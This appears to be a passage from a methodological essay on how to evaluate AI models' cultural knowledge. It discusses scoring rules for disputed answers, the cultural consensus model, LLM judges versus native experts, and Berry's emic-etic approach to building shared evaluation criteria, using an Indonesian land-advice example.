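Here p(d) is the share of members who give answer d, and q(d) is the share of the model's replies that give it. Model B scores 0.50 + 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.94, and Model A scores 0.56. Finally, the company can score the groups separately, using each group's own majority answer. In the villages, Model A then scores 80% and Model B 50%. In Padang, where most people would start with the mother, Model B scores 40% and Model A 0%.

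The majority rule suits only a claim about what most Minangkabau would advise, and it leaves out the answers of the other 44 people, most of whom live in the city. Accepting any member's answer, as BLEnD's short-answer test does, protects minority views, but one person who misheard the question can add a wrong answer to the key, and a model that names every relative will always pass. Testers can accept only answers given by at least five people in a hundred, and score only the model's first suggestion.

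Matching the whole spread of answers suits simulated survey respondents, but it is a strange standard for an adviser. Model B scores 0.94 because it sends one user to the head of the lineage and another with the same problem to his mother, without asking where either lives. Separate scores are the most informative for the company, but they need more respondents, because with 40 city dwellers, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

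The best reply may be that village families would usually go to the head of the lineage, many city families would start with the mother, and the young man should say which kind of family his is. None of the four rules gives this reply full credit. To reward it, testers have to let members judge whether a reply describes their disagreement fairly.

Testers should also work out how well a member would do. Two people picked at random from the 100 would give the same answer only about 45% of the time (0.56² + 0.36² + 0.08²). A model that always named the head of the lineage would agree with a random member 56% of the time, which is the best any model could do without knowing more about the person.

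### Estimating who knows the answer

All four rules give each member's answer the same weight. That is fair if the members hold different opinions, but not if some are guessing because they have never seen a land sale. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder offered a way to estimate both the answer key and each informant's knowledge when the researcher knows neither.

They start from the idea that knowledge makes people agree. Tennis players, for example, agree more about the rules of tennis than people who have never played. The anthropologist James Boster had found a similar pattern when he led Aguaruna people through their gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they were not guessing.

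In the *cultural consensus model*, each informant i has a competence D_i, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. An informant who does not know picks one of the L options at random. Two informants therefore match if both know the answer, and in one out of L of the remaining cases by luck:

M_ij = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/L

M_ij is the share of questions on which informants i and j give the same answer. Solving for the competences gives

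D_i·D_j = (L·M_ij − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose two villagers agree on 70% of four-option questions. The product of their competences is (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 0.60. If they are equally knowledgeable, each has a competence of √0.60, or about 0.77.

Comparing two villagers' answers with a third villager's can show whether the two are equally knowledgeable. Suppose she matches the first on 55% of the questions and the second on 47.5%, which makes the products 0.40 and 0.30. Only one set of competences fits all three products: 0.89 for the first villager, 0.67 for the second and 0.45 for the third. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and a statistical method called factor analysis finds the competences that fit best.

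The model then weights each answer by the informant's competence. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers "false", the probability that "true" is correct is 0.86. In one of Romney and colleagues' examples, the answer of a student with a competence of 0.91 almost exactly offset the opposite answer from three others with 0.77, 0.37 and 0.13.

In a test of the method, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The estimated answer key was wrong on only one question, because most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. If informants' average competence is 0.7, nine of them are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

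The *Spartacus* question shows the method's main limit. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct. This assumption does little harm when the question is what Minangkabau custom requires, since custom largely consists of what members agree on, but medical questions still need experts.

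### Testing for a single shared culture

The model rests on three assumptions. All the informants share one answer key. They answer independently, so only knowledge and luck make their answers match. And each informant is equally competent on every question, so the questions are equally hard. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that fairly large differences in difficulty have little effect on the results. Testers can more easily violate independence, for example by letting villagers discuss the questions before they answer. A shared habit of choosing the first option would also look like knowledge.

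Testers can check the assumption of a single key. If it holds, each pair's corrected match rate is the product of their two competences, so a single factor explains the table of match rates apart from noise. Factor analysis gives each factor an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern it explains. A single shared culture should produce a first eigenvalue several times as large as the second, small eigenvalues after that, and a positive competence for everyone. For the 41 students, the first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96.

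In Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town, answers from much the same people passed the test on one topic and failed it on another. She asked which of 27 diseases were contagious, and which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction in local ideas about healing. On contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. On hot and cold, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. All 24 people in the contagion interviews said diabetes is not contagious, but only 12 of 23 said it does not need a cold medicine.

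If the test fails, testers cannot justify publishing a single answer key, but the failure does not identify the cause. The questions may not belong to a single body of knowledge, the informants may not share it, or something may have gone wrong in the interviews. Two groups may also each have their own key. Romney and colleagues checked for this by separately analysing the 12 Guatemalans with positive values, but those 12 had no common key either. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) builds on a later version of the model that allows several keys at once. The model is the wrong tool if people simply have different preferences, as Romney and colleagues say.

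Answers can pass the test for a single culture even when two groups consistently disagree on some questions. Suppose the 60 villagers and 40 city dwellers answer a long list of true-or-false questions, and each group agrees perfectly within itself but disagrees with the other on one question in ten. The first eigenvalue would be about nine times the second, a better result than the students'. Yet the answer key would follow the villagers on every disputed question, and the city dwellers would appear slightly less competent. If the disputed questions are about selling land, the company would miss the disagreement it needed to know about. The company should therefore compare the groups' answers question by question even when the test finds one culture. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes another way to measure how well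 the model fits, but even a better overall measure would not replace this comparison.

Small differences in estimated competence may also be due to chance, the problem that *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* addresses. On 20 true-or-false questions, two people who both have a true competence of 0.7 can easily get estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 by luck alone. A company should not dismiss a rater over a difference like this.

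### Language models as informants

Few researchers have used the model with AI. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to World Values Survey questions in 12 subject areas and ten countries. They asked ten AI models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, how someone from each country would answer. They used six wordings with each model, which gave them 60 sets of answers per country. Then they estimated one consensus for the people and another for the AI models, and compared the consensus answers and how strongly each group agreed.

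The models' errors differed by topic. On corruption, their consensus matched the human one on 80% to 88% of the questions, but they agreed with one another more than people did. They also agreed more than people did on science and technology, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36% to 48% of the questions. On well-being, they agreed much less than people did in the five more ethnically uniform countries, which included Japan and Germany.

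Some of the extra agreement comes from the design. People answered the survey about themselves, while models answered prompts about "someone from" a country, which encourages a typical answer. Five of the ten models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and one model's answers to six wordings of a question are not independent of each other. The percentages are also hard to compare between subjects, because an exact match is easier on the four-point corruption scale than on the ten-point science scale.

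A more basic problem, as Pothugunta and Lalor rightly warn, is that high "competence" here means closeness to the majority's pattern, not better cultural knowledge. The well-being questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a safe home, so a German who went hungry last year would get a low competence score because that experience was unusual. The model would suit questions about customs better. The Indonesian company could estimate the answer key from villagers alone, then score the chatbot against it as if it were another informant.

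### Who is fit to judge

Everything so far assumes that the company has asked the right people. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters, using more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. They were shown pictures of everyday things such as cooking pots, cars and shopfronts. Some pictures were real photographs, and others came from two image generators. One person from each region judged each picture. In one task, they said which regions had similar objects and backgrounds.

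Locals were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs of their region as representative. For generated pictures the overall results were mixed, but outsiders often accepted stereotypes that locals rejected, such as rural scenes with crude buildings for Africa, or plates of meat and potatoes for Europe. One annotator in Europe mentioned that "houses were not developed" when asked how they had recognised African backgrounds. An automatic measure of how well a picture fits the name of a region also tended to give its highest scores to stereotyped pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia.

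Three people judge each picture, one from each region, so in a majority vote the two outsiders could overrule the only local. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes and recommend asking both locals and outsiders, because differences between their answers help to reveal stereotypes. But the study uses "local" loosely. A Kenyan who judges a picture of "Africa" may know as little about a market in Senegal as a Belgian does, and some annotators looked things up on Google.

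If only insiders can judge well, companies will want to know whether an LLM judge can stand in for them. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) compared five LLM judges with native-speaker experts in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. The experts wrote 103 prompts, 70 for Egypt and 33 for Iraq, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Meta's Muse Spark produced 302 responses. An expert scored each response, awarding points for required content and deducting points for errors. One prompt asked for the Iraqi nicknames for the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar notes, which come from the notes' red and green colours. Muse Spark gave several wrong names and an invented explanation, and scored −26 out of a possible 37.

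GPT-5.4, from March 2026, came closest to the experts, with scores that differed from theirs by 10.2 percentage points on average. Grok 4.3 was furthest, at 13.0 points. Four of the five judges were too lenient, by 2 to 7 points, and all five were less accurate on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones.

These figures make the judges look better than they are. The experts read each response and listed as deductions only the errors they found in it. The judges received that list, without the verdicts, and had to say which errors were present. A judge that ticked every one would have agreed with the expert on every deduction without knowing any Arabic. The study therefore shows that a model can apply a finished expert rubric fairly well, but not that it can notice what an Iraqi would notice. Samiksha's judges, which had only broad criteria, agreed with people far less.

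It is also hard to say whether 10 points is a lot, because only one expert graded each response, and experts can differ. All three models scored much higher on Egyptian prompts than on Iraqi ones. On the cultural prompts, Gemini got 67% for Egypt and 17% for Iraq. But Abdoli and colleagues found that the Egyptian experts were more lenient. Errors that take fine judgement to spot, such as attributing a custom to the wrong community, turned up about 117 times as often in the Iraqi grading. Plain fabrications, which a lenient grader is less likely to let pass, were only 1.7 times as common. Abdoli and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the models know Egypt better. A company with graders in West Sumatra and Java should have both groups mark some of the same answers before it compares their scores.

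### Agreement that comes from the choices

People can also seem to agree because nobody has shown them anything to disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four replies to everyday requests, such as one for travel advice. For most requests, the researchers had prepared two replies that leaned towards opposite ends of one of the cultural map's two dimensions, and a third that was balanced. The fourth was a model's ordinary reply.

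In every country, most people were near the middle of the map, but a substantial number fell into each quarter. The researchers then had 21 models reply to the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' average positions were in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and as self-expressive as the models' lowest scores.

The difference in sample size somewhat exaggerates the contrast between people and models. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, so their position on one dimension depends on roughly seven choices, and averages of so few choices would scatter by chance alone. The models' positions depend on about three times as many requests, so they scatter less. But chance would not put nearly all the models in the same quarter.

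When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one favoured traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average. The figure rose to 60% when they asked for four replies with diverse values in a single prompt. This is the most useful result for anyone who asks villagers to compare two replies, because a villager who wants advice that starts from religion cannot vote for it if both replies are secular. The company will then record a preference between two replies she did not want.

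The researchers used this second method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a tester can try the four scoring rules on real disagreements. Most earlier collections have only one judge per prompt, so they can't show disagreement.

### When a benchmark allows one answer

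Some benchmarks avoid the problem by leaving out questions with disputable answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short factual questions in English, each required to have a single, indisputable answer. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) rated all of them from 0 to 2 for six kinds of cultural narrowness, mostly with an automatic procedure.

Only one code gave every question the same score, a 1 for depending on written sources that are mainly in English. Zahra and colleagues call this a structural failure of validity, but it largely restates the design, since the makers wrote the questions in English and collected web sources for the answers. The code also doesn't distinguish between kinds of material. All 600 prompts that Zahra and colleagues sampled from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, also got a 1, although almost a quarter were not in English.

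In the team's main comparison, SimpleQA's average total was 1.78, against 0.64 for 50 questions the team wrote to draw on oral traditions and other neglected knowledge. All the SimpleQA questions got 1 for evidence, and all the team's questions got 0. Without the evidence score, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64, so that score accounts for nearly all of the gap.

SimpleQA's single-answer rule applies to every question, but the automatic coding found it in only 24% of them. Under the rubric's definition, the figure should be close to 100%, so it is better evidence about the coding than about SimpleQA. Even 100% would show only that the makers had followed their own rule. To show that the rule does harm, an auditor would need to know which questions it kept out, or find questions in the set where the people concerned dispute the answer.

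Zahra and colleagues found that SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, a number nobody planned. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and the researchers traced those to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4% of the benchmark concerns the Global South. Counting questions by country would therefore overstate how well SimpleQA covers Colombia, because almost all of its Colombian questions ask for dates.

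One of those questions asks when the municipality of Sonsón was founded. The municipality has an official founding date, but some histories of the place begin earlier. Testers could ask residents separately a set of questions about the town's past and check whether a single answer key fits their answers. If it does, marking one date as correct is fair to them. If some families count from an earlier settlement, the testers can accept both dates or ask for the year in the official records, which doesn't depend on the history a family tells.

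## Building a shared scale from local ones

Suppose the Indonesian company lets three communities write their own criteria for advice about family property: Minangkabau villagers, Javanese villagers and Bugis traders from Sulawesi. Three separate tests can't show which community the chatbot serves worst, and a worldwide survey might cover the wrong things. Psychologists had the same problem with personality questionnaires. John Berry proposed building the common scale after the local studies, from whatever they have in common.

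### Berry's sequence

In *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, Berry (1989) turned an idea he had published twenty years earlier into a set of research steps, with examples from work on intelligence and attitudes.

| Step | What researchers do | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Take a scale made in one culture and try it in another | An imposed etic, with scores that nobody can yet interpret |
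| Study | Find out how members of each culture divide up the subject | A separate emic account of each culture |
| Compare | Set the accounts side by side | A list of what matches and what belongs to one culture only |
| Keep | Build a scale from the matching parts | A derived etic for the cultures studied |

The company might start with clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, the four criteria of the Samiksha pilot in India. Its testers would then set that list aside and ask each community what good advice about land has to do. All three might say that it must not set brothers and sisters against each other. Perhaps only the Minangkabau would say that it must name the lineage whose consent a sale needs. The company would put the first criterion in the common scale and keep the second in the Minangkabau test. If no community cares about completeness, the company would leave it out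 of the common scale.

If the local accounts have nothing in common, the researchers have to stop at the third step and publish them separately. If the accounts do overlap, Berry, Poortinga and colleagues (2002), in *Cross-Cultural Psychology*, limit valid comparison at first to the cultures in which researchers have found the similarities, and would call a characteristic universal only after much more evidence. A criterion that the Minangkabau, Javanese and Bugis share may therefore be irrelevant to Papuans. Even when its wording matches across cultures, a shared criterion still has to pass the checks for measurement equivalence.

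The same textbook says the literature offers little practical help in separating the emic from the etic. It also reports the psychologist Gustav Jahoda's objection that the terms are confusing, because anthropologists used them for ways of studying a whole cultural system, whereas psychologists apply them to single variables. This difference may also matter for testing, since a criterion such as "consult the elders" may lose part of its meaning when testers separate it from the kinship system that determines who the elders are.

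Researchers also differ over where to begin. *An emic-etic-emic research cycle for understanding context in under-researched countries* (Galperin, 2022) draws on a project about leadership in Africa and its diaspora to propose a cycle that starts and ends with local study. Similarly, in Berry's later account, *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Berry, 2016), researchers read ethnographies and do fieldwork before they measure anyone. Starting locally is safer for an AI test because people who have seen a list of criteria tend to answer in its terms, much as the Samiksha pilot's question writers followed the examples they were given.

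### What a Chinese inventory added

Psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China built the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory around traits drawn from contemporary novels, proverbs, earlier research and informal street surveys. Some traits, such as leadership, were familiar from Western tests, but others were not, including harmony, face and *ren qing* (the exchange of favours and affection according to unwritten rules). The team tried out the questions on 1,747 people, dropped any question that nearly everybody answered the same way, and standardised the inventory on 1,998 people from different parts of China and 446 from Hong Kong.

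Many psychologists regard the five-factor model as universal. It sorts traits into neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low spirits), extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs*, Cheung, Leung and colleagues (2001) tested whether the Chinese inventory measured anything that this model left out. They gave both tests to 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou, then used factor analysis to see which scales grouped together. If the Chinese scales had measured nothing new, each would have grouped with one of the five factors.

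Six factors gave the clearest result. Four mixed Chinese and imported scales and resembled neuroticism, conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. The fifth, which the team named Interpersonal Relatedness, contained only Chinese scales, including harmony, ren qing, face and a lack of flexibility. The sixth, openness, contained only imported scales. Each inventory had therefore missed a factor that the other covered. The Chinese team had drawn on novels, proverbs and people in the street without finding openness, so a purely local study can also miss traits.

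To test whether the result held elsewhere, the team gave the four core scales of the new factor to 372 managers in Guangzhou and, in English, to 273 students in Hawaii, only 36 of whom reported a Chinese background. They compared a six-factor model with one that fitted the four Chinese scales into the usual five factors, using chi-square, a statistic that is lower when a model fits better. Chi-square was 361 for the six-factor model and 460 for the five-factor model among the managers, and 401 and 487 among the students. The sixth factor adds five adjustable numbers to the model, and chance alone would make these lower chi-square by about five.

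The comparison was somewhat biased against the five-factor model. Cheung and colleagues used the results from Hawaii to assign each Chinese scale to a single imported factor, and put flexibility under openness. Among the managers, flexibility was associated with low conscientiousness instead. A five-factor model that allowed for this would have fitted the managers' data better, though probably not by enough to close a gap of 99.

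The team also calculated how much of the variation in each Chinese scale the five imported factors could predict. Among the managers, they predicted 8% for harmony and for ren qing, 13% for face and 31% for flexibility. A low figure can mean that a scale measures something new or that it is noisy, since noise is unpredictable. The ren qing scale had a reliability of only 0.55, so at most about 55% of its variation was predictable. The five factors accounted for 0.08/0.55, or 15%, of that part, so noise in the scale does not explain why it looked independent. For flexibility, with a reliability of 0.49, the same calculation gives 63%, so the imported test already covered most of what that scale measured among the managers. Noise in the imported scales lowers all these figures a little.

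When the team fitted five unconstrained factors to the Hawaii data, the four Chinese scales did not stay together. Face and ren qing grouped with neuroticism, harmony with agreeableness, and flexibility with openness. Interpersonal Relatedness holds together well in two Chinese samples and less well outside China. It is a candidate for a derived etic, but only studies that start from other cultures' own accounts could establish it as one.

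### Eleven language groups in one country

South African psychologists came closer to Berry's full sequence because they began with several local studies at once. Alewyn Nel and colleagues published the first stage in 2012. Interviewers had asked roughly 1,200 people from what were then the country's eleven official language groups to describe people they knew well, and collected more than 50,000 descriptions. The researchers condensed these into nine broad clusters. Several resembled the imported five factors, but others, such as relationship harmony and soft-heartedness, concerned how people treat one another.

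The team used this material to build the South African Personality Inventory. In 2015, Velichko Fetvadjiev and colleagues reported giving its 146 items to 1,364 people, of whom 671 were Black, 391 White, 198 Coloured and 104 Indian, in South Africa's own categories. The answers formed six factors, and the structure was equivalent across the four groups. Four were close to neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The other two covered good and bad conduct towards other people, which the five-factor model mostly groups under agreeableness.

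The Chinese and South African teams worked from different material, and both found that imported tests didn't cover relationships enough. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The South African work is also relevant to the Indonesian company's problem, because the team produced a common scale within one country without first assuming that its language groups were alike.

### A dimension that Hofstede had missed

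Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, had Chinese scholars propose the values for a questionnaire, the Chinese Value Survey, rather than import a Western one. A network of colleagues gave it to students in 23 countries. Minkov and Hofstede (2012) report in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* that an analysis of the countries' average answers produced four dimensions. Twenty of the countries also had scores from Hofstede's survey of IBM staff. Across those twenty, three of Bond's dimensions each matched one of Hofstede's four, and the fourth matched none.

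One end of the dimension combined persistence, thrift, a sense of shame and the ordering of relationships by status. The other combined personal steadiness, protecting one's face, respect for tradition and returning greetings, favours and gifts. Each value's loading, which shows how closely its country averages follow the dimension, was between 0.58 and 0.76 in size. East Asian countries tended to score high, and African, South Asian and English-speaking ones low. Hofstede added the dimension to his model in 1991 and renamed it long-term orientation. Tests that score chatbots on his six dimensions therefore include one that began as a list by Chinese scholars.

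For students outside the Chinese world, the Chinese list was as much an imposed etic as Hofstede's. Comparing the two was useful because they came from different cultures. Chinese people would not necessarily use the resulting dimension as a category themselves. Most of the values at both ends appear in the teachings of Confucius, and thrift and tradition emerged as opposites only in comparisons of country averages. A third list, a survey of values proposed by Africans, gives the dimension some support. When researchers gave it to students in 14 countries, the results showed a mirror image of the same dimension, with African countries at one end and East Asian ones at the other.

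Minkov and Hofstede then searched the World Values Survey for ten questions that resembled the Chinese values and analysed the averages of 38 countries. They expected one dimension but found two. The first correlated with the original at 0.81 when both were scored in the same direction. Only 13 countries had both scores, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Even so, a survey built mainly by Western scholars already contained the relevant questions, and the researchers used the Chinese list to find them.

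### Whether local constructs predict anything new

A local construct can be statistically distinct from imported ones and still not be useful. The psychologist Timothy Church, who has studied personality in the Philippines, required local constructs to predict something that imported ones do not. When Michelle Yik and Michael Bond compared local and imported scales in Hong Kong in 1993, the local scales predicted no better. But the two sets did "cut the social-perceptual world differently", in Yik and Bond's words, quoted by Cheung and colleagues.

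Cheung and colleagues' three studies do not meet Church's demand, because none of them used Interpersonal Relatedness to predict anything outside the questionnaires. Other work gives modest support. Jianxin Zhang and Bond reported in 1998 that Chinese scales improved the prediction of filial piety among students in Hong Kong and Beijing. In 2002 Church and his own colleagues found that Filipino inventories added a little to the five factors in predicting some locally important outcomes. Both studies predicted outcomes that people in the culture care about. Testing only outcomes that interest outsiders would favour the imported scale.

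The Indonesian company could test its local criteria in the same way. One group of villagers would rate 300 replies on both the shared and the Minangkabau criteria, and a different group would say whether they would follow each reply. The groups are separate because a rater who likes a reply tends to score it higher on everything. Suppose the shared criteria alone explain 40% of the variation in the second group's answers, measured on replies that the testers held back from the calculation. The local criteria would be worth including if adding them raised this to 55%, but an increase to only 41% would mean they add almost nothing to the prediction.

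I would not delete a criterion on that evidence alone.

If every reply in the trial correctly says that the land passes to daughters, that criterion has no predictive value, but a family could still lose its field if a later reply gets this wrong. Two sets of criteria that predict equally well can also differ in what they explain. For example, "not helpful" and "sent him to the wrong uncle" may both predict that a villager will ignore the advice, but only the second shows a developer what to change.

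### Local answers in ready-made categories

Among AI tests, *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to Berry's second step. It uses a survey that asked people which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture were most important to them, and let them answer in their own words. The researchers took the answers from nine countries, including Indonesia, India, Japan and Brazil, and calculated the share of mentions for each of 11 facets, such as cuisine, sports and religious rituals. They call the result a Cultural Importance Vector. They then checked whether three models gave the facets the same weight.

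Respondents supplied the answers, but the facets came from a vocabulary of culture that Dev and colleagues had assembled from existing benchmarks, social theory and a language model's suggestions, and had refined among themselves. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the answers into these facets. When one Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and the birthplace of Krishna in Mathura, the model labelled the answer "Architecture/Physical Spaces", with no mention of religion. If a Minangkabau woman named the *rumah gadang*, the great house that belongs to her mother's lineage, her answer might well get the same label.

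This probably helps to explain why architecture came first in every country, with an average of 45% of the labels and 48% in Indonesia. Social practices and customs came second on average, with 14%. The word "artifacts" in the question may also have led people to name objects. Members of the research team checked 258 labelled answers and accepted 97% of the labels, using Google Translate for languages they did not know well. This check can confirm that a temple is a physical space, but not that the person who named it was thinking of a building.

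For the other half of the comparison, the team sent 85 kinds of request about each country to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeating each request five times, and used a model to identify the facets each reply mentioned. GPT-4o matched people's priorities best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini did in the other six countries. For GPT-4o and Claude, the match got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, but Gemini showed no such trend.

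The most striking result concerns the models' errors. For each facet in each country,

error = model's share − people's share

Errors correlated at 0.971 between Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.977 between Gemini and Claude, and 0.968 between Claude and GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the models share a bias from similar training data and that switching between them would hardly help.

Much of that correlation may come from the subtraction. Every model's error contains the same human figures with a minus sign, and those figures vary widely, from 45% for architecture to 0.5% for sports. If two models' shares are unrelated to each other and to people's, their errors will still correlate at

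r = S² / (S² + s²)

where S is the standard deviation of people's shares and s is that of each model's. From the study's averages, S is about 12 percentage points. Suppose each model mentions all the facets almost equally often, with random differences of about 2 points. Then r = 144/(144 + 4) = 0.97, although the two models have nothing in common except that they cover everything.

The study describes the models' replies as balanced and encyclopedic, so this case is plausible. The practical conclusion still holds, because all three models miss people's priorities in much the same way, but the explanation is less certain. A person answering a survey in one line has to choose what to mention, while a model writing several paragraphs for a traveller does not, and the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed. Comparing the models' own shares would better show whether the models resemble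 each other. Asking Indonesians to write for the same traveller would show whether people also mention everything when they have the space.

The team could complete Berry's second step by having Indonesians sort the Indonesian answers into groups and name each group, and having Italians do the same with the Italian answers. This would produce the two local accounts needed for a comparison.

### A hundred and forty dimensions in advance

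Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureScope*, took the opposite approach and worked with experts in culture studies to define 140 dimensions before collecting any data. They grouped the dimensions into three layers: institutional norms, behaviour, and core values and social structures. The layers follow the "iceberg" theory, which holds that most of a culture is hidden from visitors. For each dimension, the team searched the web with phrases such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture". GPT-4o filtered and summarised the pages, and a language model then wrote questions from the summaries. This produced 44,100 questions about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, each in English and the local language.

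The method is fast, and the team says it can extend to any culture. It can also show where a model is weak. On the Spanish-speaking material, GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly in English and 76.1% in Spanish. On the Chinese material, Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, scored 79.6% in English and 89.3% in Chinese.

But a list of 140 dimensions is no more emic than a list of six. If a community cares about something that isn't on the list, nobody will search for it. Two annotators for each culture checked samples and accepted at least 97% of the material, but they were looking for factual errors and faulty logic, not for questions that people in the culture would not think worth asking. The team did group the collected material into about 1,100 keywords to enrich its list, which adds some topics the experts had not foreseen, but only if somebody has written about them online.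 In Berry's terms, CultureScope is a very thorough first step. The Indonesian company could use it to look for gaps after the three communities have drawn up their own lists.

### Two models with the same total

Suppose the Minangkabau end up with 40 criteria for advice about family property. The Javanese and the Bugis turn out to share 12 of them, and the other 28 are the Minangkabau's alone. The company tests two models in West Sumatra, with these invented results:

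| | Shared criteria met (of 12) | Minangkabau criteria met (of 28) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 (83%) | 12 (43%) | 22 (55%) |
| Model B | 6 (50%) | 16 (57%) | 22 (55%) |

The totals are equal, but the models fail in different ways. Model A's advice would mostly be acceptable in all three communities but misses much of what is particular to West Sumatra. Model B's advice reflects more knowledge of lineages and ancestral land but fails half the criteria that all three communities insist on. Its higher local score is not enough reason to choose it for West Sumatra, because the shared criteria are Minangkabau criteria too. If one of them is that advice must not shame a relative in public, villagers may reject a reply that does so, even if it gets every detail of land custom right.

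The total also depends on how finely people divide their criteria. If the villagers merged their 28 local criteria into 14 and the models met the same proportions of them, Model A would score 16 out of 26 and Model B 14 out of 26. Model A would now be ahead, though neither model had changed.

The company should therefore publish the two scores separately, without a total. It can compare the shared score between communities if members in each place judge the replies and the testers have checked that the two groups are equally strict. For instance, it could then compare 10 out of 12 in West Sumatra with 7 out of 12 in Java. It can use the local score only to compare models in one place, because the Javanese list may be easier. A buyer also needs to see which criteria each model failed and which of those the villagers regard as essential.

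Each verdict has to rest on several questions, because with only one question per criterion, Model A's lead of 10 to 6 could be luck. Even if Model A met every shared criterion that Model B met and four more, four differences between equally good models would all favor the same model one time in eight.

### What it costs

The company has to pay for three local studies before it has a common score. The fees need not be high, judging by the Samiksha pilot, but comparing the communities' lists takes a lot of work. If each community lists 40 criteria, there are 1,600 possible matches between any two lists and 4,800 across the three pairs. Software can propose the likely matches, but people who know both communities have to check them.

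Adding a community can shrink the common scale but never expand it. If three communities share 12 criteria and villagers in Papua share only nine of them, the scale for all four has nine criteria, and the testers must recalculate the old scores before comparing them with the new ones. They may prefer to keep the 12-criterion scale for the original three and report the nine-criterion scale beside it. Some criteria will also be shared by only two of the original three communities, and the report should list them that way.

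After enough communities have joined, the common scale could consist of little more than clarity and politeness, which the company could have listed without asking anybody. The local studies would still have been worth doing, because they would show how much each community wants beyond that.

### Who decides that two criteria are the same

Building a shared scale requires someone to decide which local criteria match, and so far the people who hold those criteria have rarely made that decision. The Cultural Importance study used a language model to group a temple with a market. Cheung and colleagues relied on factor analysis, which can show that two scales vary together but not that they mean the same thing. In South Africa, the researchers condensed the descriptions.

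Two cultures can word a criterion almost identically but mean different things by it. Suppose the Minangkabau say that a young man must "speak to his elders before he acts", and the Javanese say almost the same. A researcher would naturally merge the two as respect for elders. If a chatbot then advised the young man to ask his father first, Javanese villagers might approve, but Minangkabau villagers might not, because his father belongs to a different lineage and has no say over the land of the son's lineage.

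The company can look for such cases by having both communities judge the same replies, each by its own version of the criterion. If they pass and fail the same ones, the two versions work alike, at least for those replies. Agreement is informative only if the replies vary enough. If each group passes 90 replies out of 100, the two will agree on about 82 by chance, so agreement on 85 is hardly evidence of a match. If each passes 50, they will agree on about 50 by chance, so agreement on 85 is much stronger evidence. Testers can also change one detail, such as which relative the reply names, and see whether only one group changes its verdict.

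Researchers should propose matches between criteria, and either community should be able to veto a match. If one does, each criterion stays on its own community's list. This will sometimes keep apart two criteria that are really the same, and the company will lose a valid comparison. It can restore that comparison later if both communities change their minds, because it still has the separate scores. But if it merges two different criteria and keeps only the combined verdict, it can't recover what each community thought.
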